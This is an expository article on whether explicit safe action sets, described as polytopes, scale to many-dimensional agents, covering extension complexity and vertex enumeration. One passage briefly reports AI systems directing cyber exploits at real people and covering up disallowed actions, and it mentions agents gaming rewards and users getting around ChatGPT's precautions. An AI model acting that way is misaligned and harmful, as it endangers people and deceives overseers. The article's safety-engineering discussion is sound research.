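# Whether explicit sets of safe actions can scale to high-dimensional agents

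## What it means to specify safety as a set of allowed actions

In control engineering and machine learning, an agent is a system that observes the state of its surroundings and outputs an *action* at each step. The *action space* is the set of all actions it could output at a given step. If each action is a list of n numbers, n is the *dimension* of the action space. A thermostat that picks one heating level has a one-dimensional action space, and a robot arm that sets a separate torque for each of its seven motors has a seven-dimensional one. A language model that writes sentences or operates other software is also an agent, though its actions are not obviously lists of numbers.

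One way to make an agent safe is to specify in advance which actions it may take and block all others. The permitted actions form the *safe action set*. This set usually depends on the state, since a speed that is harmless on an empty road can be lethal behind a stopped lorry. *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (2025) gives the usual formal version, in which each state has its own set of feasible actions within the full action space, and the agent must maximise reward while choosing only from that set. This is ordinary engineering for machines with two or three controls. Whether it can work for a robot with many joints, or for an agent that writes emails, depends on how one represents the set and what one wants to do with it.

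### A cart with two controls

Suppose a warehouse cart takes two numbers at each step. The first, a₁, is its speed as a fraction of its top speed. The second, a₂, is how sharply it turns in either direction, as a fraction of its sharpest turn. The cart can drive straight at top speed or turn as sharply as possible at very low speed, but it tips over if it turns sharply at high speed. So the engineer adds the limit a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1.5.

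| Limit | Row of A | Entry of b |
|---|---|---|
| speed at most 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| speed at least 0 | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| turn at most 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| turn at least 0 | (0, −1) | 0 |
| speed plus turn at most 1.5 | (1, 1) | 1.5 |

Stacking the rows gives a matrix A and a column b, and the safe action set is every action a with Aa ≤ b. This is the *inequality description* of the set. The set is a *polytope*, a bounded region with finitely many flat sides; in this case it is a square with one corner sliced off. The *vertex description* of the same set lists its corners, which are (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1) and (0, 1). Every safe action is a weighted average of these five points, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. By the Minkowski–Weyl theorem, every polytope has both descriptions (Houska, Müller and Villanueva, 2024, *Polyhedral Control Design*).

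Suppose the controller outputs (0.9, 0.8), which is both fast and sharp. This action satisfies the first four rows but fails the last, because 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7, which exceeds the limit of 1.5. The closest safe action is (0.8, 0.7), which lies on the sliced edge. It is a weighted average of two corners, with 60% weight on (1, 0.5) and 40% on (0.5, 1).

In two dimensions, a list of the set's sides is as short as a list of its corners, so it hardly matters which one the engineer keeps. But a box in twenty dimensions has 40 sides and more than a million corners.

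### Explicit sets, penalties and trained habits

The cart's table is *explicit*. Someone wrote it down, so another person can read it, argue that 1.5 is too high for a loaded cart, and work out the consequences without switching the cart on. Two more common ways of making an agent behave lack this property.

One way to discourage unsafe actions is to put a penalty in the reward. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score, the designer can subtract points whenever the cart tips. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe how this can fail. A hand-made reward may overlook some detail, and the agent may find a way to score well while behaving unsafely. Even a correct reward guarantees nothing about the trained agent, which may do badly in states unlike those it trained on. The agent may also learn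 to be safe but neglect the task. They still see wide use for penalties where mistakes do little harm, since a penalty needs no model of how the machine works. But the agent has to behave unsafely before a penalty can teach it anything, which makes penalties a poor fit for a machine near people.

The other is a trained tendency to generally do the right thing. Anthropic, the AI company, argued for this approach in its January 2026 announcement of a constitution for its Claude models. The company grants that firm rules make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable", and keeps a few for high-stakes behaviour, but it prefers to explain its reasons, because rules can work badly in situations their writers did not foresee. A system trained this way has no table in which to look up why it acted, as the cart does. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*,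 reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. His team at Anthropic now spends much of its effort on finding out afterwards why a model acted as it did.

Besides being open to inspection, an explicit set offers a guarantee that does not depend on the agent's intentions. If only actions in the set can reach the cart's wheels, the guarantee holds whether the controller is well trained, badly trained, or trying to tip the cart over. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds a research programme on this idea, with three components: a mathematical model of the world, a written specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system's behaviour meets the specification. The safety argument then does not depend on how the AI was built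 or whether anyone understands it. The paper contrasts this approach with testing, which can miss failures however long it lasts. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release.

In small control problems, safe sets have worked as promised. Krasowski and colleagues compared several ways of enforcing a safe set on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor, and all of them kept the system safe during and after training.

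Safety then depends on the set, which someone has to write. Dalrymple and colleagues, who advocate this approach, acknowledge the difficulty. Writing the set is routine for controllers but hard for a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice, since whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about the edge cases. A proxy may be easier to measure, but proxies tend to fail once a capable system optimises against them. The cart's limit of 1.5 is itself a proxy for the risk of tipping, which also depends on the load and the floor. A controller built to finish quickly will spend much of its time at that limit, where an error in the number matters.

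They reply that nearly every approach to AI safety needs a formal statement of what the system should do, so the difficulty is not unique to this one, and that better AI will help people draft and criticise specifications. This seems right, but the approaches still differ in how accurate the specification must be. A roughly correct reward can still train a useful agent, whereas a filter must classify every action, and each error either blocks useful work or allows harm.

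A polytope also presupposes that actions are points in a space and that a mixture of two safe actions is safe. This is true for the cart but not for emails, since the average of two emails is not an email. Krasowski and colleagues note that where actions are separate options instead of points on a scale, there may be no usable distance between them, in which case "the closest safe action" has no meaning. Even a perfect set of permitted outputs restricts only outputs, while people mostly care about outcomes, and linking the two requires a model of the world.

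### What one may ask of a specification

One may want to do at least six things with a safe set, and they differ greatly in computational difficulty. Describing these differences requires a few terms from complexity theory.

The computation a problem requires grows *polynomially* with the problem's size if it stays below some fixed power of that size, such as the square or cube. It grows *exponentially* if each unit added to the size multiplies it by some factor, such as two. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast (polynomial-time) method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose "yes" answers are quick to check given the right evidence. A problem is *co-NP-complete* if its "no" answers are quick to check given the right evidence and it is at least as hard as every other problem with that property.

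Nobody has a fast method for any problem with either label, and most experts believe that none exists, though nobody has proved it. Lance Fortnow calls the underlying question, P versus NP, the biggest open problem in mathematics in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity blog, 3 December 2026). He cautions that the labels concern the worst case, and programs may still work well on the instances people care about.

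The most basic operation is to *test* whether an action is in the set. For the cart, this means checking two numbers against five inequalities. Testing from the list of corners takes slightly more work, because one has to find weights that make the action a weighted average of the corners, or show that none exist. This is a linear program, the problem of maximising a linear function subject to linear inequalities, which computers solve quickly.

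An action that fails the test can be corrected by replacing it with the closest safe one, as with the move from (0.9, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.7). This nearest-point correction requires solving a small optimisation problem at every step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Control-Affine Systems with Vertex Networks* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2020), whose two-dimensional example supplies the cart's limits, describes a way to avoid solving this problem. Its neural network outputs weights on the corners of the safe set, so every action it can produce is safe by construction. The method requires the corners to be known.

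If a second engineer adds limits that protect the battery, and both sets of limits must hold, the two specifications can be combined by putting all their inequalities in one list. This doesn't work when the specifications are lists of corners, and Zheng and colleagues call computing the combined set directly from the corners intractable in general.

One may also want to compare two sets of allowed actions, for example to check whether a revised rulebook permits anything the old one forbade. How hard this is depends on whether each set is described by inequalities or by its corners. *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (2019) reports that three of the four possible pairings can be checked in polynomial time, but that checking whether a set given by inequalities lies inside a set given by corners is co-NP-complete. In the cart example, a single action that is in the first set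 but not the second is enough to show that containment fails, while showing that it holds requires ruling out every such action.

Deriving the safe actions from a model of the world is harder than specifying them directly. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a specified safe action set, which comes with the problem, from a derived one, which contains the actions after which every possible next state is safe. According to the paper, enforcing a specified set takes little computation, whereas enforcing a derived one may be computationally intractable even when the safe states form a simple convex region. The agent must also be able to stay in the region of safe states, a property called control invariance. In *Verifying Control Invariance of H-Polytopes is coNP-Complete*, Villanueva and Houska (2026) prove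 that checking this property is coNP-complete for regions given by inequalities. For regions given by corners, the same check takes polynomial time. Combining specifications is instead easier with inequalities than with corners, so neither description is efficient for every task.

In practice, engineers enclose the possible next states in a larger, simpler region and permit an action only if the whole region is safe. This gives an *inner approximation* of the true safe action set, which leaves out some safe actions but contains no unsafe ones, provided that the model covers what the machine can do. Krasowski and colleagues state that safety cannot be proved without such a model.

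Finally, designers could try to learn the set from examples instead of writing it by hand, but examples underdetermine it. If no recorded run has a speed and turn that add up to between 1.4 and 1.6, it is impossible to tell from the records whether the limit is 1.4 or 1.6, and more records of the same kind will not help. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar problem in learning rewards from human behaviour, where most sources of data leave the reward ambiguous even in unlimited quantity.

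### Four senses of scaling

Whether safe action sets "scale" is at least four questions, and the answers need not agree.

People usually take scaling to mean adding action dimensions, from the cart's two numbers to an arm's seven to the thousands inside a language model. The worst-case results matter most for this kind of scaling. *Some Algorithmic Problems in Polytope Theory*, a catalogue of such results, lists the hard comparison above as co-NP-complete in general but polynomial for any fixed dimension. As long as the cart has two controls, its engineers can keep adding limits without running into exponential growth.

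Increasing the number of constraints in a fixed dimension is much easier than increasing the dimension. The computation needed to test an action grows in proportion to the number of constraints. Houska and colleagues argue that convex optimisation, which includes linear programming, can handle polytopes with thousands or even millions of sides and corners.

An action that consists of a whole plan has more dimensions than a single step. Ten steps of the cart, for example, make up twenty numbers. *Trusted Polytopic Action Sets for Fast Planning in Underactuated Systems* (2026) works with such plans, and each point of its polytope is a list of parameters that encodes a short stretch of motion. The alternative is to choose one step at a time, but then the definition of a safe action must cover what happens afterward, because a cart that drives at a wall satisfies all five limits until it hits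 the wall. Krasowski and colleagues therefore count an action as safe only if it leads to a safe state in which another safe action is available. By induction, an agent that takes only safe actions always has another one available.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the model, however. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, that lower bound is about 37% after a thousand steps.

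In the last sense, the set of safe actions changes with the state. Zheng and colleagues give an example with the same limits as the cart's, except that the two numbers are now displacements of a point that must stay inside a unit square. From the middle of the square, at (0.5, 0.5), the point can move at most 0.5 along either axis, so the safe set shrinks to a box with sides of 0.5, and the coupled limit of 1.5 no longer has any effect. After a move of (0.1, 0.1), the sides shrink to 0.4. The machine has to work out the new set before each action. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds this into the neural network, whose last layer moves each proposed action into the convex set for the current state.

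This takes computing time and reduces the ease of inspection that made explicit sets attractive. The engineer now writes a procedure that produces a different table for every state, and a reviewer can check the procedure but will never see most of the tables.

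## How many inequalities or corner points a safe set needs

If a machine has to compute a new safe set before every action, the description of that set should be short. The description's length depends on the number of controls, but even more on the shape of the set.

### Cubes, cross-polytopes and simplices

Suppose a robot has n motors, and its action lists each motor's torque as a fraction of that motor's maximum, from −1 (full reverse) to 1 (full forward). If these limits are the only constraints, the safe set is a *cube* with 2n facets. Each corner sets every motor to full forward or full reverse, so the cube has 2ⁿ corners.

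If the motors share a power supply and the absolute values of their torques may add up to at most 1, the safe set is a *cross-polytope*. An absolute value isn't linear, so the inequality description needs a separate row for every pattern of signs. With two motors the rows are a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1, a₁ − a₂ ≤ 1, −a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1 and −a₁ − a₂ ≤ 1, and each further motor doubles their number. There are only two corners per motor, where that motor uses all the allowed torque, either forward or in reverse.

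If the motors share the budget but can only push forward, the safe set is a *simplex*. It has n + 1 facets, one for each motor's lower limit of zero and one for the budget. It also has n + 1 corners, one where every motor is off and one for each motor using the whole budget.

| Shape | Count | n = 6 | n = 20 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | facets | 12 | 40 | 200 |
| Cube | corners | 64 | 1,048,576 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
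| Cross-polytope | facets | 64 | 1,048,576 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| Cross-polytope | corners | 12 | 40 | 200 |
| Simplex | facets | 7 | 21 | 101 |
| Simplex | corners | 7 | 21 | 101 |

With six motors, either description is practical for any of the three shapes. With twenty, the longer list for the cube or the cross-polytope takes up roughly 170 megabytes, which a computer can store but can hardly rebuild a hundred times a second. With a hundred motors, that list would be too large for any computer to store.

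Each of these shapes has at least one short list, but a robot may well have both kinds of limit, and then both lists can be long. For twenty motors with individual limits of ±1 and a shared budget of 10, the safe set has 1,048,616 facets and 189,190,144 corners.

### The most corners a list of limits can produce

Forty inequalities define the cube in twenty dimensions, which has 1,048,576 corners. A different set of forty inequalities can produce many more, and the exact maximum is known. In *The maximum numbers of faces of a convex polytope*, McMullen (1970) proved that among all polytopes with a given dimension and number of corners, the *cyclic polytopes* have the most facets. Taking the points (t, t², …, tⁿ) for some values of t as corners gives a cyclic polytope in n dimensions.

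Fukuda (2004), in *What is the best upper bound of the numbers of k-dimensional faces*, also gives the theorem with the roles of corners and facets exchanged. If n is even, so that n = 2k, a polytope with m facets has at most

m/(m − k) × C(m − k, k)

corners, where C(p, q) is the number of ways to choose q things out of p. The cart of the previous section has m = 5 and k = 1, and the formula gives 5/4 × 4 = 5, which is the number of corners it has. For forty inequalities in twenty dimensions the formula gives 40/30 × C(30, 10) = 4/3 × 30,045,015 = 40,060,020 corners, about 38 times as many as the cube has.

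Avis and Jordan (2018), in *Comparative computational results for some vertex and facet enumeration codes*, use the reverse of this extreme case to test software that converts one description to the other. Their polytope has 40 corners and 40,060,020 facets. The corner list takes up 12 kilobytes and the facet list 15.6 gigabytes.

An engineer would not arrive at such a set by accident, since its coordinates have up to 33 digits. The theorem is more useful as a guarantee in low dimensions. For an arm with seven joints and 100 limits, Fukuda's formula for odd dimensions allows at most 285,760 corners, which is manageable. The same 100 limits on twenty controls could produce more than six trillion. It is also hard to find out how far a particular set falls below the maximum. *Some Algorithmic Problems in Polytope Theory* lists counting the corners of a set given by inequalities as #P-complete,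 which makes it NP-hard as well.

### Shorter descriptions with auxiliary variables

The effort limit on twenty motors can be stated in one line of English, but it has over a million facets. It needs that many inequalities only if they are written in terms of the torques alone. With twenty extra variables, 41 inequalities are enough.

Give each motor i an *auxiliary variable* tᵢ, to be thought of as its allowance of effort, and require:

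- aᵢ ≤ tᵢ for each motor (20 inequalities);
- −aᵢ ≤ tᵢ for each motor (20 inequalities);
- t₁ + t₂ + … + t₂₀ ≤ 1 (one inequality).

An action is safe if some choice of allowances satisfies all 41 inequalities. This defines the same set as before. If an action's absolute torques add up to at most 1, setting each tᵢ equal to |aᵢ| satisfies every inequality. Conversely, if some allowances satisfy all the inequalities for an action, then aᵢ ≤ tᵢ and −aᵢ ≤ tᵢ, so each |aᵢ| is at most tᵢ. The absolute torques therefore add up to no more than the sum of the allowances, which is at most 1.

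With two motors, for example, the action (0.5, −0.4) passes with allowances of 0.5 and 0.4. The action (0.7, −0.5) would need allowances of at least 0.7 and 0.5, which together exceed the budget.

The 41 inequalities define a polytope in forty dimensions, twenty for the torques and twenty for the allowances. The effort limit is its *shadow*, which is what remains when one drops the allowances. The forty-dimensional polytope is a simplex, which needs the fewest inequalities and corner points of the three shapes above.

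A description of this kind is an *extended formulation*, and the *extension complexity* of a set is the smallest number of inequalities in any of its extended formulations. Equations don't count, because one can use them to eliminate variables. However, testing an action now means finding suitable auxiliary values, which in general requires solving a linear program, although for the effort limit these values are obvious.

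For the robot with individual limits and a shared budget of 10, adding tᵢ ≤ 1 for each motor and raising the budget from 1 to 10 gives 61 inequalities, instead of a million facets or 189 million corners.

Extension complexity never exceeds the number of facets or the number of corners, whichever is smaller. The number of corners is a bound because a list of corners is itself an extended formulation, with the weights on the corners as auxiliary variables. Fiorini, Kaibel and colleagues (2011), in *Combinatorial Bounds on Nonnegative Rank and Extended Formulations*, also prove that no extended formulation of the n-dimensional cube has fewer than 2n inequalities, the number in its ordinary description.

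*Extended Formulations in Combinatorial Optimization* (Kaibel, 2011) collects many other cases. Suppose a controller must assign twenty jobs to twenty time slots, one job per slot, and its action lists the slot number of every job. The polytope spanned by these actions has 1,048,574 facets and 20! corners, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Auxiliary variables reduce the description to 400 inequalities. They form a 20 × 20 grid in which yᵢⱼ is the share of job i that goes into slot j. Each of the 400 entries must be nonnegative, and every row and column must sum to 1. The slot number of job i is then the sum of j × yᵢⱼ over all slots.

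Rules joined by "or" also take few inequalities to describe. If a drone must obey either 10 limits for indoor flight or 15 for outdoor flight, a construction by Balas that Kaibel describes needs 10 + 15 + 2 = 27 inequalities. But the resulting set also contains every weighted average of actions from the two modes. If the modes are "pass to the left of the pole" and "pass to the right of it", the average of two safe actions can hit the pole. Requiring that exactly one mode applies rules out these mixtures, but then the description is no longer a linear program.

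When several machines have separate limits, their inequalities add up while their corners multiply. Ten carts have 50 inequalities and 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 corners. Several mathematicians had conjectured that extension complexities add up too, until Y. Shitov released a counterexample in early November 2026. Liu (2026), in *Unbounded savings in the extension complexity of Cartesian products*, gives a 24-dimensional set that needs 40 inequalities, while two independent copies need only 79 in total. Liu also constructs pairs of sets for which the saving is a fixed fraction of the total. These examples are contrived, and an engineer can still add the machines' inequality counts to get an upper bound. A hundred independent copies of a machine need at most a hundred times the inequalities of one, whatever the total dimension.

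### Why some sets have no short description

To prove that no choice of auxiliary variables will help, one needs a way to reason about all of them at once. Mihalis Yannakakis found one in 1991. It starts from the *slack table*, which records how far each corner of the set is from each limit. This is the slack table for the cart:

| Limit | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) | (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
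| speed at most 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| speed at least 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| turn at most 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| turn at least 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| speed plus turn at most 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Suppose the set has an extended formulation with r inequalities. Each original limit follows from adding up those inequalities with nonnegative weights. Each corner, with its auxiliary values filled in, has r new slacks, one for each new inequality. The slack table's entry for a given limit and corner is the sum of the corner's new slacks, weighted by the limit's weights. So the table is a product of two tables without negative entries, one with r columns of weights and the other with r rows of slacks. Yannakakis proved the converse, so the extension complexity is the smallest r for which such a factorisation exists.

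For the cart this number is 5, by a result on polytopes with few corners in Padrol (2016), *Extension complexity of polytopes with few vertices or facets*, so the cart's table of limits can't be made shorter. The number is hard to find for larger sets. Kwan, Sauermann and Zhao (2020), in *Extension complexity of low-dimensional polytopes*, report that the best general algorithm for computing the smallest r takes exponential time, so in practice someone has to think of the right auxiliary variables.

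The theorem also gives lower bounds. Each of the r terms in a factorisation adds positive amounts to a rectangular block of the table, which pairs a group of limits with a group of corners and cannot contain any zeros. If covering the positive entries takes exponentially many of these blocks, the extension complexity is exponential too.

Fiorini, Massar and colleagues (2011), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Polytopes in Combinatorial Optimization*, used this argument to settle a question that Yannakakis had left open. The travelling salesman polytope has one coordinate for each pair of cities, and its corners are the round trips that visit every city once. The paper proves that every extended formulation of this polytope for n cities has at least 2 to the power c√n inequalities, for some positive constant c. The proof doesn't assume that P differs from NP.

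Finding the shortest round trip is NP-hard, but a polytope can need exponentially many inequalities even when computers can solve the underlying problem quickly, as they can for finding the best matching. A *matching* pairs up some or all members of a group. *The matching polytope has exponential extension complexity* (Rothvoss, 2013) shows that the matching polytope needs at least 2 to the power cn inequalities for a group of n. The result also raises the travelling salesman bound to the same form and extends to polytopes that closely approximate the matching polytope.

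The difficulty comes from groups of odd size. Suppose three robots may pair up to carry loads, and an action gives each of the three possible pairs the value ½. Each robot belongs to two pairs, whose values add up to 1, so no robot exceeds its limit of one partner. But the three values add up to 1.5, and three robots can form only one pair, so this action is not a mixture of valid pairings. Excluding it requires a separate limit for the trio, and the same is true for every other group with an odd number of members, three or more. Twenty robots have 524,268 such groups.

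About n⁴ blocks can cover the positive entries that these limits contribute, so counting blocks isn't enough to prove this bound. In that covering, an entry of size k lies in roughly k² blocks, but it should lie in only k. Rothvoss proved that every covering with few blocks covers the large entries too many times, so no small factorisation exists.

These bounds describe how the number of inequalities grows and give little information about a team of twenty. With the constants Rothvoss chose, the proof covers only groups of more than 2,000. The smallest known formulation is also exponential. Szusterman (2026), in *Markovian protocols and an upper bound on the extension complexity of the matching polytope*, describes matchings with about n³ × ln(n) × 1.5ⁿ inequalities, the first upper bound below 2ⁿ. This is fewer than the plain list of limits only for teams of about 48 or more robots.

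*Two Linear Programs are Better than One* (Black, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of the lower bounds by describing a set P through two other sets, Q and R, where adding every point of P to every point of Q gives R. To find the best value over P, one solves a linear program over R, solves another over Q and subtracts. For one family of polytopes, this reduces an exponential number of inequalities to about n⁸, though n⁸ is already 25.6 billion for n = 20. The paper also proves that almost all matroid base polytopes, a standard class, still need exponentially many inequalities with this method. The method suits finding the best action better than it suits a safety filter. To test a single action a, a filter would have to check that all of Q, shifted by a, stays inside R.

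Padrol's bounds are discouraging for sets without special structure. Even with auxiliary variables, a random polytope in n dimensions with m facets, of the usual kind in which exactly n facets meet at each corner, needs at least 2√(n(m − 1)) − n + 1 inequalities. In twenty dimensions, this bound is 9,140 for a polytope with 1,048,576 facets, compared with 41 inequalities for the effort limit. For one with forty facets, the bound is 37, so auxiliary variables save at most three inequalities. Sets built from recorded data have a similar limit, since Kwan and colleagues prove that the extension complexity of the convex hull of N random points on a sphere of fixed dimension grows like √N.

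### Which safety rules have this form

Most limits on physical machines concern amounts, such as torque, speed, force or power. Forty such limits give a description with forty inequalities, whatever the dimension, and the results on matchings and round trips don't apply. Budgets shared among controls need only a few auxiliary variables, even when they involve absolute values.

Rules about arrangements, such as who works with whom or in what order things happen, can require very many inequalities, and a small change in the rule can greatly change the number. Assigning n robots to n tasks takes n² inequalities, using the same grid as for the time slots. But *The Exact Bipartite Matching Polytope Has Exponential Extension Complexity* (2022) proves that the number becomes exponential if some robot–task pairs are marked red and the assignment must include an odd number of them. Assigning workers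 to machines and time slots at once is a three-way matching, for which Fiorini and colleagues report lower bounds by Avis and Tiwary.

Routes and networks also vary in how many inequalities they need. A path from one point to another through a one-way network without loops needs one inequality per link, but no short list of inequalities describes a round trip that visits every site. A set of radio links that connects n robots without any redundant link can be described with on the order of n³ inequalities. According to *(Approximate) Symmetric Extension Complexity of the Spanning Tree Polytope* (2026), it is not known whether n² would be enough.

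An arbitrary list of permitted combinations is the worst case. Suppose an agent has n switches, and its designers approve some of the 2ⁿ settings one by one. There are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible lists of approved settings, far more than there are extended formulations of polynomial size. Rothvoss (2011) concludes from this count that some lists have no polynomial-size formulation (*Some 0/1 polytopes need exponential size extended formulations*).

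However, these bounds all concern polytopes that contain every mixture of the permitted arrangements, and a filter often doesn't need such a polytope. If an agent proposes a complete round trip, a program can check that each site appears once. If it proposes a set of purchases, the program can add up the prices. Even for mixtures of matchings, Rothvoss notes, a fast method can find a violated limit without checking every one. A polytope with a short description becomes necessary when a linear program has to choose the best permitted arrangement, or when the controller outputs fractional values and the filter must correct them using an explicit list of limits.

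## The cost of converting and comparing polytopes

Some safety methods, such as the neural network of Zheng and colleagues, need the corners of a set that its designers wrote as a list of inequalities. Computing the corners from the inequalities is called *vertex enumeration*, and the reverse is called *facet enumeration*.

Tiwary (2008), in *Complexity of Computing the Projection of Polytopes*, notes that an efficient method for either of these problems gives an efficient method for the other, provided one also solves a linear program. The linear program finds an action strictly inside the set to use as the origin. With (0.5, 0.5) as the origin, the cart's limit "speed at most 1" becomes a₁ ≤ 0.5, or 2a₁ ≤ 1, and its coefficients give the point (2, 0). The five limits become the points (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2), (0, −2) and (2, 2). Their convex hull has five sides, one for each corner of the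 cart's set. For instance, the side from (2, 0) to (2, 2) corresponds to the corner where the speed limit meets the tipping limit, which is (1, 0.5) in the original coordinates.

The output can be so much longer than the input that no method could be fast relative to the input alone. The twenty-dimensional cube, for example, is defined by forty limits but has about a million corners. Researchers therefore ask for *polynomial total time*, where the running time stays below some fixed power of the combined length of input and output. Crude methods still fail this standard. At least n limits hold with equality at every corner of an n-dimensional polytope, so one crude method is to try every choice of n limits, compute the point where they meet and keep it if it satisfies the rest. For the cube, that means about 138 billion choices, or 131,000 for each corner found.

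### Methods for listing corners and facets

David Avis and Komei Fukuda published a much better method in 1992, *reverse search*, which runs the simplex method backwards. The simplex method solves a linear program by moving along the edges of a polytope to better and better corners, until no neighbour is better. If a fixed rule picks the next corner, each corner has exactly one route to the best one, and these routes form a tree. Reverse search starts at the best corner and explores the tree outwards.

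For the cart, let the score of a corner be 2a₁ + a₂, and let the rule be to move to the neighbour with the highest score:

| Corner | Score | Next corner under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | none, this is the best |
| (1, 0) | 2 | (1, 0.5) |
| (0.5, 1) | 2 | (1, 0.5) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0.5, 1) |
| (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) |

The search begins at (1, 0.5) and checks its neighbour (1, 0). The rule leads from (1, 0) back to (1, 0.5), so the search moves to (1, 0) and records it. The rule leads from (0, 0) to (1, 0), so the search records (0, 0) next. The other neighbour of (0, 0) is (0, 1), but the rule leads from there to (0.5, 1), so the search skips it and backs up to the start. It then records (0.5, 1) and, from there, (0, 1). It checks (0, 0) again from (0, 1) but skips it, because the rule leads from (0, 0) to (1, 0). The search stops with five corners, each recorded once.

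The program doesn't need to store the corners it has visited, because the rule alone determines which branch a corner belongs to. Avis and Jordan found that their reverse search program used negligible memory, while other programs needed most of the memory on a 128-gigabyte machine for some problems.

How long reverse search takes depends on how the limits meet. In a *simple* n-dimensional polytope, exactly n facets meet at each corner, and the method runs in polynomial total time. If more than n limits meet at a corner, the polytope is *degenerate*, and the program may reach the same corner through many choices of n limits. Avis and Jordan's program listed the 3,628,800 corners of a simple nine-dimensional polytope in 37 minutes. It took about 20 days for a 15-dimensional polytope with 368 limits and only 32 corners, because an average of 151 million choices of limits led to each corner.

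The main alternative is the *double description* method, which adds the limits one at a time and keeps the list of corners up to date. Without the tipping limit, the cart's set is a square. Adding the limit a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1.5 removes the corner (1, 1) and creates new corners at (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), where the new side crosses the old edges. But the list can become very long partway through, even if the final list is short, and how long it gets depends heavily on the order in which the limits are added.

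Avis and Jordan tried four double description programs on the polytope with 32 corners. One finished in a day and a half and another in 17 days, while the other two had produced nothing when their runs ended after 57 and 76 days. Reverse search converted the 40 points with 40,060,020 facets in under three hours, but none of the four programs could convert them. It seems very hard to tell from a list of limits which program can convert it. More hardware does help, since reverse search finished the 20-day problem in under 42 minutes with 1,200 processor cores.

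*Quickhull* is a popular method for facet enumeration in low dimensions. It starts from a simplex whose corners are among the given points and discards every point inside it. Then it picks a facet with points beyond it, takes the furthest of these, deletes all the facets visible from that point and builds new ones connecting the point to the edge of the hole. It repeats this until no points remain outside. The running time can grow roughly like the number of points raised to half the dimension (rounded down), because the number of facets can grow that fast. Doubling the number of points multiplies this worst case by about 8 in six dimensions and by about 1,000 in twenty. According to *Some Algorithmic Problems in Polytope Theory*, an algorithm by Chazelle is guaranteed to achieve this rate in any fixed dimension, and no algorithm can do better in the worst case because it has to list all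 the facets.

Programs such as Qhull, the standard implementation of Quickhull, calculate with rounded numbers, so they can miss a corner. This matters if a safety argument relies on having checked every corner. *Novel upper bounds for Borsuk numbers from contact points and spherical partitions* (2026) checks Qhull's output for more than 150,000 polytopes in four and five dimensions. A second program uses exact arithmetic to check that every edge from a corner on Qhull's list leads to another corner on the list. If so, the list is complete. If a corner were missing, some linear score would be highest only there, and following edges that raise the score from any listed corner would eventually reach it, but those edges lead only to listed corners. If the check fails, a slower exact program is used instead. *Formally Certifying the Vertex Set of a Polyhedron Faster than Informal Enumeration*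 (2026) produces a formal proof that a list of corners is correct, using the polytope's inequalities and a certificate built from the output of reverse search.

*Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* says that conversion is often impractical beyond two or three dimensions. The nine-dimensional example shows that this is too pessimistic for a conversion that an engineer runs once, offline. The claim is more reasonable for a robot whose safe set changes with the state, because the robot would have to repeat the conversion many times a second.

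### Whether a fast general method exists

Nobody has found a method that runs in polynomial total time on all polytopes, or proved that none exists. The closest negative result concerns unbounded regions, which are defined by finitely many inequalities but extend forever in some direction. In 2008, Leonid Khachiyan and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a list of such a region's corners is complete. So no method can list all the corners of every such region in polynomial total time unless P = NP.

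Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues (2008), in *Characterization of the Vertices and Extreme Directions of the Negative Cycles Polyhedron*, extended the result to unbounded regions whose corners have only 0s and 1s as coordinates. Both proofs turn a logical formula into a network of weighted one-way links. The region's corners correspond to the loops with negative total weight. Many such loops are short and easy to find, but a long one exists only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. Deciding whether the short loops are the only ones is therefore NP-hard.

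Safe action sets are normally bounded, since motors have maximum torques. For bounded polytopes the question has been open for decades, and the 2026 results described below don't settle it. Adding a limit that cuts off the unbounded region would make it bounded, but would also create new corners, possibly exponentially many. A method could then spend exponential time listing them and still be within the time allowed. Boros and colleagues also show that the corners and unbounded directions of their own construction are easy to list together, so bounding that construction in this way cannot give a proof.

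In *Forbidden vertices*, Angulo, Ahmed and colleagues (2018) came close to settling the bounded case by proving that finding the *best* corner not on a given list is NP-hard, even for bounded polytopes. Their proof cuts off an unbounded region in this way and scores every new corner worse than any original one, so the best unlisted corner shows whether an original corner is missing from the list. Listing corners, however, requires finding only *some* unlisted corner, which might be easier.

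Corners are easier to list for *0/1 polytopes*, whose corners have only 0s and 1s as coordinates. These polytopes describe switches, assignments and other yes-or-no choices. In 1998, Bussieck and Lübbecke published a simple algorithm for listing their corners. It fixes the first coordinate at 0 and solves a linear program to check whether the polytope contains any such point. If it does, some corner starts with 0, and the algorithm moves on to the second coordinate. After following the 0s, it goes back and tries the 1s. Each dead end is detected within one step, so the time between one corner and the next is polynomial.

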